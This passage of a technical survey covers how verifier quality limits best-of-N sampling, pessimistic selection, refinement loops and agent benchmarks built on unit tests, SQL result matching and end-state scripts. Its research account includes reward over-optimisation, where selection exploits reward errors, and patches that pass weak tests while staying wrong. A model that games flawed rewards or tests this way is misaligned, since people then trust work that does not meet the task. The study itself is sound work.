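Two simple verifiers show how much this can change the result. Each gives only a high or a low score, and best-of-N breaks ties at random. The first gives a high score to every right response and half of the wrong ones. The second gives it to 55% of the right responses and 5% of the wrong ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75. With p = 0.2, their accuracies are:

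| N | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 61% |
| Limit | 33% | 73% |

The earlier formula gives the limit if the initial slope of the ROC curve replaces TPR/FPR. This slope is 2 for the first verifier and 11 for the second. If some correct responses score above every incorrect one, the limit is 100%, even if the verifier ranks the remaining responses at random.

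Accuracy at small N is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any accuracy curve observed up to some N and levelling off below 100%, there are verifiers that match it arbitrarily closely over that range, but whose accuracy eventually goes to 0% or to 100%. On one school mathematics question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

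Information beyond the accuracy curve allows better choices. Iyengar's planning method estimates difficulty and error rates from a pilot set of tasks with correctness labels and verifier scores, then determines how to spend a budget on new tasks. Its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

Sampling until a response scores above a threshold approaches the same ceiling as best-of-N. For the same average number of draws, it is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that responses with higher scores are never less likely to be right. But it is harder to run in parallel, and the number of draws is unpredictable.

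Training against the verifier may not exceed the ceiling either. If the reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. The formula gives the share of these responses that are correct.

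### Coverage

The other limit comes from the reference policy, which has to produce good responses often enough. The usual measure is the coverage coefficient

C = average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses y drawn from π*

A large C means poor coverage. If π* is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, every ratio is 1/p, so C = 1/p. A task with p = 0.02 therefore has C = 50.

In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) set a limit on C to restrict how far the target policy can depart from the reference. They study how much less accurate a sampling method is than the most accurate policy within that limit. With p = 0.2, the most accurate policy is right 60% of the time if the limit is 2 and always right if it is 5.

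They find three regimes as the limit rises. At first the shortfall grows, though only because the target improves faster than the sampling method. With TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1 and a limit of 2, their method is right about 49% of the time against the target's 60%. In the middle regime the shortfall can shrink or grow, depending on the verifier. In the last regime it stays constant at

(1 − p) · (1 − p·J/s)

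where J = TPR − FPR is the measure that Wu and colleagues used for their verifiers. This simplifies to (1 − p)·FPR/s, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so it is the same ceiling again. J alone does not determine it. The two verifiers in the last table both have J = 0.5, but their ceilings are 33% and 73%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow the true quality of a response to be any number in a fixed range. They measure the reward's accuracy by ε², its mean squared error over responses from the reference policy. For every selection method there is then a case in which it falls short of π* by at least

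¼ · √(C·ε²)

With C = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same average reward error does more harm when coverage is poor, because the average is taken mostly over ordinary responses, while π* concentrates on rare ones.

### Why drawing more can make things worse

Apart from constants and a logarithm, Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall of best-of-N is

C/N + ε·√N

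The first term falls as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises because the reward can be badly wrong about rare responses. A response with probability 1/N contributes only 1/N of its squared error to ε², so its error can be as large as ε√N. With ε = 0.05, the reward could give a perfect score to a worthless response that the model writes once in 400 attempts, and best-of-400 would draw it 63% of the time.

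This can happen even with a nearly perfect ranking. Suppose 20% of responses are right and 0.1% are wrong in a way that earns the top score. The right ones come next, and all other wrong ones score lowest. The verifier then orders 99.9% of pairs of right and wrong responses correctly, and best-of-N gives:

| N | Right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 24 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

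Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. Dorner and colleagues show that when responses are either right or wrong, over-optimisation occurs only if the ROC curve is not concave. The curve here is not concave, because the highest-scoring responses are less likely to be right than those scoring just below them.

Choosing N well helps, but the best N depends on C and ε, which users rarely know and which differ between tasks. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward 1,000 times more accurate would reduce the shortfall by a factor of 100 for best-of-N and 1,000 for the best possible method. The difference disappears if the ratio π*/π_ref has a small maximum as well as a small average. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the maximum and average can both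 equal 1/p, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to distrust high scores on rare responses. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to sample from

π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (R(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum when the penalty for leaving the reference is a χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. The weight rises linearly with the score, while the KL penalty makes it rise exponentially.

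In the example where 0.1% of responses are misleading, suppose the misleading responses score 1, the right ones 0.9 and the rest 0. With β = 0.01, the linear rule returns a right response 98.5% of the time. The exponential rule does so only 0.9% of the time, because a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

In practice, the method draws N responses to estimate λ and then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight. It needs only samples and scores, so it also works with a black-box model. Once N is large enough, drawing more responses no longer weakens the guarantee, and with a suitable β the guarantee matches the best possible rate. But someone still has to choose β. In the example, a β below 0.0001 would make the linear rule return only misleading responses.

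The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small model, with four learned rewards. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single draw, for best-of-N with N = 8,192 and for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K), best-of-N | School maths, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
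| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimism prevented the one clear loss and otherwise made little difference, with most of the gaps within the margin of error. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, since Huang and colleagues used the best β for their method but did not look for the best N. The reward model mattered more than the selection rule.

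Pessimism has a drawback too, because it can pass over a truly exceptional response. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the degree of pessimism to each prompt. The method scales scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates a number κ from the highest ones. (This κ is unrelated to the one in Setlur and colleagues' theorem.) In their model, the chance that a response scores within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). For u = 0.1, this chance is 1% when κ = 0.5 and 56% when κ = 4.

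If high scores are rare, strong optimism is worthwhile, because a cautious rule would seldom choose one of the few outstanding candidates. If they are common, favouring the very top brings little extra quality and mostly picks out errors in the reward. Hsu and colleagues set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, and choose among the candidates with weights

[1 + (α − 1)·R/t]^(1/(α−1))

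where t controls how strongly the score counts. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With t = 0.1, a response scoring 0.9 is 55 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.7 times as likely under the linear one.

On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 responses, best-of-N typically over-optimised and the fixed pessimistic rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule generally reached a higher accuracy than the pessimistic one, without best-of-N's later decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 responses, and most agents could not practically produce that many. A more serious problem is that κ depends only on the scores, so two tasks with the same scores get the same treatment even if the top response is excellent in one and worthless in the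 other.

### Theory without an accurate reward estimate

Huang and colleagues' bounds require the scores to be numerically close to the true quality, although selection depends only on the order of the scores. They acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

Two papers from 2026 avoid the assumption by describing the reward with two score distributions, one for right responses and one for wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) starts from this description, and Iyengar derives the success rate of best-of-N from it. As N grows, that rate approaches the share of right responses among those with the highest scores, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

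When scores are normally distributed, their spread can matter more than their mean. If right responses have a mean score of 1 and wrong ones a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is only 0.76. Very high scores still come almost entirely from right responses, so best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. Raising the standard deviation for wrong responses to 1.5 lowers the AUC only to 0.71, but the highest scores then come almost entirely from wrong responses, and accuracy eventually falls toward zero.

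*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces the coverage coefficient with the part of π* that exceeds M times the reference policy. On a task with p = 0.02, the policy that gives only correct responses makes each of them 50 times as probable as the reference does. With M = 25, half of that policy's probability exceeds the limit. Even a perfect reward cannot remove this limit, because best-of-N returns a response at most N times as often as the reference policy produces it.

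All of these results concern choosing between finished responses. An agent that selects an action at every turn makes many choices, and its errors can add up. If each choice has an independent 1% chance of ruining the run, a 100-turn run survives only 37% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes the same danger for verifiers that judge partial answers, whose seemingly harmless errors can grow into complete failures as the model keeps writing.

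## Refinement experiments with good, sparse and noisy scores

Chakraborty and colleagues refine responses with a method they call iterative agent decoding. It puts the best and worst responses so far into the next prompt, asks for a better one, and keeps the new response only if it scores higher. They compared this method with best-of-N on several tasks, and on one task they also deliberately degraded the score. The runs with degraded scores are their most direct evidence that agents need an accurate verifier.

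### The tasks and their scores

In Sketch2Code, the agent has to write the web page shown in a rough wireframe sketch. In Text2SQL, it answers questions from the BIRD benchmark by writing database queries. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop, such as black loafers in size 10.5 with rubber soles for less than $60.

| Task | Score used inside the loop | Result reported |
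|---|---|---|
| Sketch2Code | Layout similarity to a reference page | Layout, text and image similarity to that page |
| Text2SQL | A Gemini 1.5 model's judgement of the query | Execution accuracy |
| WebShop | A model's judgement of whether to revise an action | Success rate and progress rate |

The July 2025 abstract also lists InterCode, in which an agent writes code, runs it and uses the output to write more. The appendix with the no-decline proof describes only the other three tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues posted two different versions of the text that month, less than ten hours apart, so accounts of the experiments may differ depending on which version they use.

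Layout similarity measures how well the parts of a page, such as buttons, images and blocks of text, overlap with the same parts of the reference page. The overlap for each part is the area its box shares with the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a button is the right size but sits half its width too far to the right, the boxes share half a button's area and together cover one and a half, so the overlap is 1/3, or 33 on a scale of 100.

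### Web pages from sketches

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the pages, with six generations per sketch.

| Method | What chooses the page | What the prompt adds | Layout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The model itself | The model's own comments | 19.89 |
| Best-of-N | Layout score | Nothing | 25.75 |
| Refinement | Layout score | Best and worst page so far | 26.75 |
| Refinement with a judge | Layout score | The same, plus comments from a judge that sees the reference | 27.95 |

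A single page from this model scored about 18. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among six pages by their layout score, and refinement added one more point. With two pages per sketch, refinement was 3 to 4 points ahead of best-of-N, and its lead narrowed as the number of pages grew.

When Chakraborty and colleagues asked the model to improve a page, they put only the first 200 to 300 tokens of the best and worst pages into the prompt, because complete pages made the new ones too similar to the old. By their figures, a full page has roughly 3,500 tokens, so each excerpt was less than a tenth of a page. An HTML file often begins with its style rules, which determine much of the layout, and this may be why such short excerpts helped.

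The judge in the last row was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model than the one writing the pages. It compared the code of the current page with the code of the reference page, and its comments sometimes included pieces of HTML. Chakraborty and colleagues capped the comments at about 200 tokens, but some of the extra 1.2 points may still have come from comments that revealed parts of the answer.

The low score for self-critique is weaker evidence for an accurate verifier than it looks, because self-critique also uses different feedback. The model comments on its own page without seeing the reference, and its comments can be vague. One of them, "The HTML structure and CSS styling do not reflect the provided wireframe", gives the model little idea of what to change. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that the model is a poor judge here because a sketch looks so unlike a screenshot of a finished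 page. One could test this by keeping the best and worst pages in the prompt but having the model pick them instead of the layout score.

### A verifier that needs the answer

The layout score is both the verifier and the main reported result. Best-of-N picks the page with the highest layout score, and adding pages to the pool cannot lower that maximum, so best-of-N could not decline on this measure. Only the size of its rise, from 20.41 to about 25.7, is an empirical finding. The same is true of refinement, since each page it keeps has a higher layout score than the last one it kept.

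Users would not have the reference page, just as they would not have BIRD's reference queries, so a deployed agent could not compute this score. The experiment shows what refinement can do with a verifier that is right by definition, but it does not test how well refinement works with a verifier that users could obtain.

Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether the loop raised the layout score while making the rest of the page worse. This is unlikely, because text similarity and image similarity rose too. They also point out that the benchmark's metrics have a correlation of about 90% with human satisfaction. But all three metrics compare the page with the reference, so the check doesn't make up for the missing verifier.

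### Refinement without randomness

Refinement might have scored higher only because it produced more varied pages. To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers to one prompt are nearly identical and best-of-N has almost nothing to choose from. At temperatures of 0, 0.05 and 0.1, best-of-N plateaued near 21.9 however many pages it drew, while refinement passed 26.

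They conclude that the gains come from the feedback and not just from sampling. The result does show that refinement doesn't depend on random sampling, because each round changes the prompt and so changes the page, but almost any change to the prompt would do the same. A useful control would label the worst page as the best, or show the model two earlier pages chosen at random. If refinement still passed 26, the verifier's information would matter only for the final choice.

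The low-temperature comparison also overstates refinement's practical advantage, since nobody would run best-of-N on identical samples. At the usual temperature of 0.6, refinement led by one point, compared with four at the low temperature.

### Sparse scores

Chakraborty and colleagues made the feedback sparse by giving a score only to pages above a threshold. They tested low, medium and high sparsity.

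Suppose six pages have layout scores of 14, 17, 19, 22, 16 and 25, and a page below the threshold counts as 0. With the full score, the loop moves from 14 to 17, 19, 22 and then 25. With a threshold of 20, the first three pages tie at 0, so the loop keeps the page that scored 14 until the page that scored 22 arrives. It still ends at 25. With a threshold of 26, all six pages tie at 0, so the loop keeps the first page.

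A threshold can create ties, which make the loop improve less often. But it never ranks a worse page above a better one, so the loop still cannot get worse by the layout measure.

This example leaves out the effect on the prompt. While all pages tie, the loop has no basis for labeling one the best and another the worst, so the labels give the model no useful direction. Best-of-N uses the score only once, after drawing all the pages, and needs just one page above the threshold. This difference would explain why refinement's lead over best-of-N shrank as the feedback became sparser.

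### Noisy scores

For noisy feedback, they added random numbers from a normal distribution to the scores. Whether this changes a comparison depends on how far apart the two pages are. If their true scores differ by g and each score gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the worse page comes out ahead with probability

Φ(−g / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy.

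| True gap between the pages | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| 5 points | 0.02% | 4% | 24% |
| 10 points | practically 0 | 0.02% | 8% |

Mild noise therefore leaves the results of most comparisons unchanged if the pages differ by several points, as they probably did. With normally distributed scores, the best of six pages is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. A rise from 18 to 25.75 then implies a standard deviation of about 6 and an average gap of about 7 points between two pages for the same sketch. Later in the loop, the competing pages are closer in quality, so the same noise causes more mistakes.

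Noise can also have a lasting effect if the loop stores its best page's score instead of rescoring the page. A page that scored too high by chance then stays until another page beats that score. Among six equally good pages with σ = 5, the winner's recorded score is on average 6.3 points too high, and a page that is really 5 points better will often lose to it.

Clean refinement raised the score by nearly 9 points over a single page, and degrading the feedback reduced that gain by about 4 to 5 points, or about half. This is fairly good evidence that the quality of the score matters, because the task and the model stayed the same. But a bad score can both make the loop keep the wrong page and put misleading examples into the prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Using the degraded score in the prompt and the clean one to choose the page would separate them.

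Gaussian noise is also a mild kind of error, since it is as likely to raise the score of a good page as that of a bad one. A model judge may instead overrate the same kind of wrong answer every time, and a loop that rewrites its answers to raise the judge's score can drift towards those wrong answers.

### Database queries

The Text2SQL experiments are closer to real use because the judge needs no reference answer. A Gemini 1.5 model drafts a query, and a judge model scores it and suggests changes. The judge can see what the query returned, so it can easily spot syntax errors. After several rounds, the loop keeps the highest-scoring query. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the loop several times per question and took the majority result.

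Refinement was more accurate than best-of-N for the same number of model calls, including the calls for judging and commenting. Counting calls this way is fair, but best-of-N chose by agreement among the query results rather than by the judge's score, so the two methods differed in the verifier as well as in how they generated queries.

Refinement reached an execution accuracy of 68.05% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.97% with GPT-4o. The best earlier method in the comparison, which excluded methods that rely on fine-tuning, was E-SQL with GPT-4o at 65.58%. Refinement's lead with GPT-4o was therefore 0.39 percentage points, or about six of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. Many of that set's annotations are wrong, so a six-question lead means very little. The 2.5-point lead with Gemini 1.5 Pro also reflects the change of model.

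### Online shopping

On WebShop, Chakraborty and colleagues compared a single run with best-of-3 and with three steps of feedback. Success means the purchased product meets every requirement, while the progress rate gives partial credit.

| Model | Method | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single run | 29.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best-of-3 | 30.31% | 74.12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Refinement | 38.3% | 71% |
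| GPT-4o | Single run | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | Best-of-3 | 41.09% | 74.21% |
| GPT-4o | Refinement | 44.68% | 74.6% |

These are the largest gains over best-of-N in the paper's tables. One failure of the plain agent suggests what needed fixing. A customer wanted a faux-leather ottoman measuring 60 × 40 × 40 cm. The agent found a matching product in the wrong size, then searched again and got irrelevant furniture. In a successful run for the same request, the agent opened a footstool listed at 40 × 40 × 40 cm, selected the larger size and bought it.

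It is unclear how much of the gain came from the verifier. A model judge decided whether the agent should revise an action or go ahead with it, while best-of-3 again chose by agreement. The revision prompts also included advice, such as to focus on key attributes and to write actions in a particular format. A weaker model, an early Gemini 1.5 Flash, could not follow that format without several rounds of feedback. Giving the single-run agent the same advice would have shown how much the advice alone helped.

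With Gemini 1.5 Pro, success rose by 9 points while average progress fell by 2.5. If a successful run counts as full progress, turning a failure into a success can only raise the average, so other runs must have made less progress than before. The drop may be chance, since the table gives no error margins and agents vary from run to run. But a correctly ordered score should prevent this kind of decline, at least if the user values partial progress.

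### Newer models and longer runs

Refinement's advantage shrank when Chakraborty and colleagues moved to a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The baseline score on Sketch2Code rose from 18 to 23, and on database queries best-of-N came closer to refinement but still scored lower.

The closest later test, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), covers ten newer agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It assembles 496 long tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. To study the effect of longer runs, five of the agents were told to keep working whenever they tried to finish, until the text of the run reached a set length.

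Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though it sometimes fell from the start. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, each increase in length up to 112,000 tokens brought a statistically significant gain, but the step to 128,000 did not. Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash revise their work after GPT-5 checked it. This raised scores, most clearly in coding, but they still levelled off or declined as runs got longer.

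The agents continued from their latest state instead of returning to the best earlier one, so these runs did not replicate iterative agent decoding, and the no-decline proof does not cover them. Li and colleagues found that agents often failed at greater lengths on tasks they had solved at shorter ones. Some of these failures are due to chance, since each length was a fresh run.

Wu and colleagues give a simple model of loops that always continue from the latest answer. Let α be the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer and β the probability that it breaks a right one. If a share Q of answers is right, the share after one more revision is

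Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, one revision raises a share of 50% to 60% but lowers a share of 90% to 84%. With further revisions, both approach α/(α + β), which is 75%. Wu and colleagues measured this level in three settings and found that it ranged from 29% to 95%, so the same number of revisions can help in one setting and do great damage in another.

Constant values of α and β can explain why accuracy levels off or falls from the start, but accuracy can rise and then fall only if revisions get worse during the run. Li and colleagues suspect that this happens because the growing history interferes with the agent's reasoning.

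Independent attempts avoid that problem but require the agent to choose among them. In the same study, going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half. The agents' own choices captured only part of this gain, and the choices sometimes got worse with more attempts. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the runs than the agents that produced them. However, one of the two tests of self-judgement counted only runs that had succeeded, so an agent that approved everything would have scored perfectly on it.

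Keeping the best answer helps only if the verifier can recognise it. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that returns the answer in a run that wins the most of eight verifier votes, with ties going to the earlier answer. Iterative agent decoding chooses the same way, although in this experiment each revision started from the latest answer. The prompts were deliberately bad, so most revisions made the answer worse. With a verifier barely better than chance (J = 0.03), only about 34% of the final answers were valid, compared with 79% under their rule with a five-vote margin. In the other settings, adding this margin changed the share of valid answers by between −4 and +8 percentage points.

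## Tests, execution results and similarity metrics as rewards

Most heuristic rewards for agents come from unit tests, checks of the returned data or the final state, or similarity to a reference answer. Responses are judged here by whether they succeed, because their probabilities under the optimal policy π* are a poor measure of quality. A reward misorders a pair if it scores a failed response above a successful one.

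### Errors that tie and errors that reverse

A pass/fail rule can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). It ranks a wrong response above a right one only if it makes both mistakes on the same task.

If a set of tests accepts some wrong programs but never rejects a right one, every right program scores 1, the maximum. A loop that keeps its best response therefore never swaps a right program for a wrong one. Such a loop is equally safe with a rule that rejects some right responses but never accepts a wrong one.

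One-sided errors still do harm. With the lenient rule, a loop that reaches a wrong but accepted program stays there. With the strict rule, the loop may hold a correct response that scores 0, and best-of-N may have to pick at random from rejected responses.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the patch passes tests that come from the developers' fix. All passing patches tie with a score of 1, and all failing patches tie with a score of 0.

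In one issue, Django, a framework for building websites, has to pass a database password to another program. The password must be passed as text, so the developers' fix converts it first. But the test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 patches without the conversion passed this test, although they fail when the password is a number.

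To see how common this is, Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that the official fix affects. GPT-5 then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the agents' patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

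The number of bad patches found depends on how thorough the tests are. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, identified 26 tasks with insufficient tests, while the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 251 tasks.

However, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict. They required details specific to the official fix, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them. With those tasks excluded, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Some individual verdicts are also debatable, such as whether a patch is wrong if it fails only for numeric passwords.

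Strengthening tests can even make the ranking worse. Tests whose only fault is passing some wrong patches can tie a wrong patch with a right one, but they never rank it higher. If a new test requires the exact error message from the official fix, a right patch with a different message fails, while a wrong patch with the same message may still pass and rank above it. Tests from open-source projects can have this fault from the start. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write them to validate one specific change, which can make them too strict for other valid solutions.

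### What maintainers would accept

Code can also pass its tests without being fit to use. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench Verified projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

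Maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) puts the models' approval rate about 24 percentage points below their test score. Roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to detect. The tests give a clean patch and a messy one the same score if both pass, so optimizing for that score does not favor the clean one.

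False negatives seem to be rarer here. Maintainers found a valid patch among those that failed the tests for only 1 of 27 issues. The sample is small, but it suggests that these tests mostly produce ties. Current agents may do better, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents could not revise their patches after review as a human developer would.

A deployed agent does not have the benchmark's tests. It often writes its own, and the usual check on such tests is that they fail on the faulty program and pass on the official fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies a stricter check. It pairs 619 tasks with patches from many different agents and measures whether tests accept the right patches and reject the wrong ones. Both measures are needed, since a test that always fails would reject every wrong patch.

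### Counting the tests passed

The share of tests a program passes is a finer reward than whether it passes them all. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) uses this share to rank programs for contest problems. In its harder comparisons, the wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests, so an all-or-nothing reward would score them the same as a program that passes none.

The share of tests passed gives refinement a graded score to improve, but it can rank wrong programs misleadingly. Suppose the right answer is "no" in eight of ten tests. A program that always prints "no" scores 0.8, while a nearly finished program with one misplaced line might crash every time and score 0. Both programs fail, so they are equal by the standard of success, but the second is a much better starting point for the next round.

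### Inputs that tell programs apart

A fixed set of tests covers only a small fraction of the inputs a contest problem allows. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs disagree. The model can run both programs on trial inputs before it writes a generator for the final input. Its training reward was 1 if the outputs differed, 0 if they matched, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules. Computing this reward doesn't require the correct output, which is often as hard to find as a solution.

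To choose among 64 programs, they ran each one on 512 inputs. On every input, each program that produced the most common output got one vote, and they chose the program with the most votes. The table gives the accuracy with programs from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model.

| Problem set | No selection | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the trained model's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
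| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The choice of inputs mattered more than their number. On USACO, 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests worked much better than 64 random ones, and the trained model's inputs worked even better.

A vote can also reverse pairs. Suppose 30 programs share a mistake and 20 are right. All 50 tie on an input that doesn't trigger the mistake, but the 30 wrong programs win the vote on one that does. An input that separates right programs from wrong ones therefore helps only if the right programs form the largest group.

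The method also exposed a wrong program that had passed a benchmark's full set of tests. The program had to repeatedly remove neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list, score the difference within each pair, and maximise the total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two accepted programs returned different totals, 159 and 167.

The first answer, 159, is achievable. Removing 98 and 77 scores 21, and removing 86 and 25 scores 61. This makes 2 and 79 neighbours, and removing them scores 77. No sequence of removals scores more than 159, so 167 is wrong. The second program did not properly enforce the rule that two numbers must be neighbours when they are removed. Fixed tests also decided which programs counted as correct in the table, so it may include some incorrect programs among the successes.

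### Rows that match by luck

A wrong database query can return the same rows as the reference query by luck. Suppose all four schools in the earlier example are active, with scores of 640 and 460 in district A and 590 and 580 in district B. The table compares the reference query with two others, first on this data and then after each of two separate changes to it.

| Query | Original data | With a closed school in district C that scored 700 | With 560 instead of 460 in district A |
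|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: best active school | A | A | A |
| Best school, active or not | A | C | A |
| Highest mean of active schools | B | B | A |

On the original data, the query that doesn't exclude closed schools ties with the reference, because no closed school scores above 640. With the last change, all three queries tie. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes the same problem with missing conditions, and adds that on sparse data many different wrong queries return no rows, so their results match.

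One remedy is to compare the queries on several databases. A query that matched the reference in all three columns would have to be the reference or very similar to it. When *SynSQL* (2026) required agreement on several versions of each BIRD database, accuracy was 6% to 9% below the official figure. This method catches only queries that match by luck, and does not correct the many faulty reference queries in BIRD. It can even make the faulty references more influential, because a correct query is less likely to match a faulty one on every database.

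A correct query can also fail if it returns the right columns in a different order, or the right rows in a different order when the question did not specify one. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), two ways of comparing results gave accuracies 12 points apart for the same agent.

Comparing results is a much weaker check for queries that call an AI model inside the database, for instance to classify the text in each row. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) measured this on two systems that support such queries. On one, the check accepted only 36.0% of correct queries and rejected 90.9% of incorrect ones. On the other, it accepted 25.0% of correct queries and rejected 33.3% of incorrect ones, so an incorrect query was more likely to pass than a correct one.

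A query that matches the correct result by luck is more of a problem if the user plans to run it again. The query without the filter returns the right district today but may not next year. *R³-SQL* (2026) therefore groups queries by their results and then uses a learned score to choose among queries with the same result.

### The state a run leaves behind

For agents that operate websites or computers, a script can inspect the result of the run. If the task was to buy a book, the script looks for the order, however the agent found the book. It can also read files and settings that no screenshot shows. All runs that pass get the same reward, including those that took useless detours or bought something else as well, unless the script checks for these.

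These scripts often reject successful runs. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. The experts judged 83.8% of the runs accepted by the official rules to be successful, but the rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. So for every 100 successful runs, the rules rejected about 44 and also accepted about 11 failed runs. Because both kinds of error are this common, reversals are likely on some tasks.

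The experts' labels are not fully reliable. Two annotators agreed on whether a run succeeded for 89.3% of the runs they both labelled. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 runs labelled successful and judged that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the task asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot.

A more recent audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), used GPT 5.5 on 165 web tasks under four settings. Reviewers examined the runs that the automatic check had failed and changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. This added 9 to 14 successes per setting, or 15.5% to 24.6% of the corrected totals. Common causes of the mistaken failures were a right answer in the wrong format, a change to the website that the check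 missed, and an incompatible final action after the work was done.

The errors also made longer runs seem harmful. With a memory aid and up to 15 actions, the agent passed the automatic check on 49 tasks, but with up to 25 actions it passed on only 43. After correction, the totals were 58 and 57. The reviewers did not recheck accepted runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores, and the true totals may be lower.

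Scripts that check desktop tasks have similar limits. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hand-written checks are inaccurate for open-ended tasks and for tasks with several valid solutions. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, the scripts for office tasks compare the agent's output with a reference file. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test for model judges, adds a manual inspection of every office-task run because the scripts can miss details and mislabel runs. If a script wrongly rejects a run, that run is wasted, and an agent that keeps working afterwards may undo what it had achieved.

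### Similarity to a reference

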